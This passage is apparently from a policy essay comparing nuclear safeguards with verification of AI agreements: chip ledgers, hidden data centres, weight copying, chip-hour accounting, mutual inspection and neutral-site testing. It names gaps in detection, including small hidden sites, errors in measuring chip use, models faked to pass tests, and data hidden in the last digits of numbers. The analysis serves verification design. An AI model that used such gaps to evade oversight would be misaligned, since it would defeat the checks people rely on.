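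New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, the initial gap would stop growing. It should also matter less as old chips break down, whereas plutonium from the 1960s is still usable.

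Until then, inspectors would have to search for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. This estimate rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Their comparison of proposals suggests that most concentrate on known data centres and pay less attention to finding hidden ones, as IAEA safeguards did with nuclear sites before the Additional Protocol.

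### Weights and chip-hours

The ledger works for chips because moving a chip leaves a gap where it was, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so every account still balances. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a storage drive that Baker and colleagues price at $90. They consider chips easier to account for than data or algorithms because chips take up more space and AI chips have relatively few other uses. Once a banned model exists, its owner can copy it to places where no inspector would look, so counting chips is more useful for preventing a training run than for containing its result, although running the model for many users would still take many chips.

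Chips also keep no trace of past use, so inspectors would have no equivalent of swipe samples. Examining a chip would not show whether it had been used for a forbidden training run or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need a second ledger that records how chips are used.

In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The operator might declare 40 million for training, 26 million for serving users and 6 million for idle time and repairs. Inspectors could compare the total with the data centre's electricity use and rerun parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. But electricity meters and estimates of how hard the chips were working have errors, and an error of 1 per cent is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations.

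Chips are thus countable items, but their use is like bulk material. A single data centre of this size has the same problem as a large reprocessing plant, where the standard error exceeds the quantity inspectors want to detect. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that small-scale uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error and go undetected. They rely on other kinds of evidence, such as records the chips produce.

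### National accounts and independent conclusions

Krawec examined 24 IAEA verification tools and looked for an AI version of each. The AI version of the physical inventory listing would be a confidential report on all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rated its feasibility low because it would need a central verification body with the power to demand the report.

The nuclear record suggests that states need not wait for an international body, since Euratom's accounts came before the IAEA's checks. A government could require hardware reports under its own law and use them against theft and smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar system for American exports, including orders to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. It presents export checks as a way to test methods that a later international agreement could use.

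National ledgers are useful to an international body only if they record the same things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. Most of the others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Even in nuclear safeguards, where everyone reports the same elements by weight, Britain's site records do not always match its reports to the IAEA.

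Some countries will also have weak authorities, as in nuclear safeguards. This would matter less for AI at first, because a few countries have most of the large data centres. It would matter more if smaller data centres became powerful enough to be used to break the rules.

Even with good national accounts, an international body would need to reach its own conclusions. As with Euratom's samples, random rechecks would catch a careless regulator more easily than a single deliberate deception. If the body reinspected ten of 50 certified data centres, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of choosing the one where a government was hiding a project. It would therefore need some evidence of its own from every one of the largest sites.

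National regulators could still help inspectors find out who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report any violations they discover. A government that promptly reported a violation would probably not be responsible for it, but one that failed to report an obvious violation would look complicit.

### Instruments that both sides trust

Authenticating the operator's instruments proved expensive at Rokkasho, and inspectors verifying AI would have the same problem authenticating chips. An inspectorate that relied on security features inside an American chip would have to trust the company that designed it. China would be as reluctant to do so as the United States would be to trust a chip from Huawei.

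Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate monitoring devices that both sides examine before installation. Engineers could attach some of these to existing chips, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Experience at Rokkasho supports starting now, while companies are still designing the next data centres, and keeping several kinds of evidence. The IAEA likewise started during the design stage at the J-MOX fuel plant.

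### Inspection between rivals

*How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Harack and colleagues mention that states could send experts to inspect one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force already do to check each other's anti-money-laundering rules. ABACC shows that neighbours can do this with sensitive technology, but the inter-Korean talks show how easily such inspections can fail to start.

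An AI agreement could follow Brazil and Argentina and open every building with more than a set number of chips to inspectors, so that refusing entry would be a breach. This would avoid the veto over sites that each Korea had. It would also be less one-sided than the Korean proposals, because both the United States and China have large data centres and advanced AI companies.

Mutual inspection would probably work better for chips than for software. An Argentine engineer who visits a Brazilian enrichment plant may learn something useful about centrifuges, but an expert who reads a rival company's code could learn what gives that company its main advantage. Other countries would also have to trust the two inspectorates, because no higher body would check their findings the way the IAEA checks ABACC's.

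### Testing a model without seeing it

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Harack and colleagues describe in their longer study how this might work:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the developer's data centre before use.
2. While the chips work, the hardware produces short codes that fix what they did without revealing it.
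3. The developer later takes the full records to a second data centre in a neutral country, which both sides control.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes, run the inspectors' secret tests on them and release only the results.
5. The neutral data centre deletes the records.

One installation could show compliance with global, regional and national rules. This would avoid much of the kind of duplication that Euratom and the IAEA spent decades trying to reduce. But no existing system does all this, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published a robust solution to some of the security problems. They think a few years of serious effort might be enough.

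A simpler arrangement, like the one for the covered centrifuges at Resende, would not work for AI because data do not obey a material balance. Harack and colleagues warn that even an inspector who saw all the data entering and leaving a data centre would not know their full meaning, because the operator could hide information in the last digits of ordinary numbers.

With today's technology, managed access would often fail if a developer covered its code and data, because inspectors would have too little evidence. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing a chip count, since the number of chips in a building reveals little about how a company trains its models.

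### Whether chips measure the danger

Critics of the nuclear analogy can object that inspectors who count chips would be measuring the wrong thing. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and its weight and composition largely determine whether it is enough for a bomb. An AI model's danger depends on what it can do, and the number of chips indicates that only roughly. Testing the model directly is harder than weighing plutonium, because existing tests are limited and, as Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the answers.

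Defenders can reply that inspectors do not have to measure danger to verify a rule. If an agreement forbids training above 10²⁵ operations, inspectors need to know how much training took place, not how capable the model became. Scher and Thiergart use limits on training because they consider AI safety too poorly understood to base an agreement on proof that a model is safe. The IAEA also relies on a substitute, counting material because it cannot measure a government's intentions.

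This reply is convincing for agreements that cap or halt training. It does not help with an agreement that allows powerful models as long as they are safe, because inspectors would have to judge whether the models themselves are safe.

States would have to keep lowering even a simple cap on computing, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less of it. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, can do no more today than in 1970. Each reduction would bring more data centres under the cap, including smaller ones, which are the hardest to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit could hold indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to build defences.
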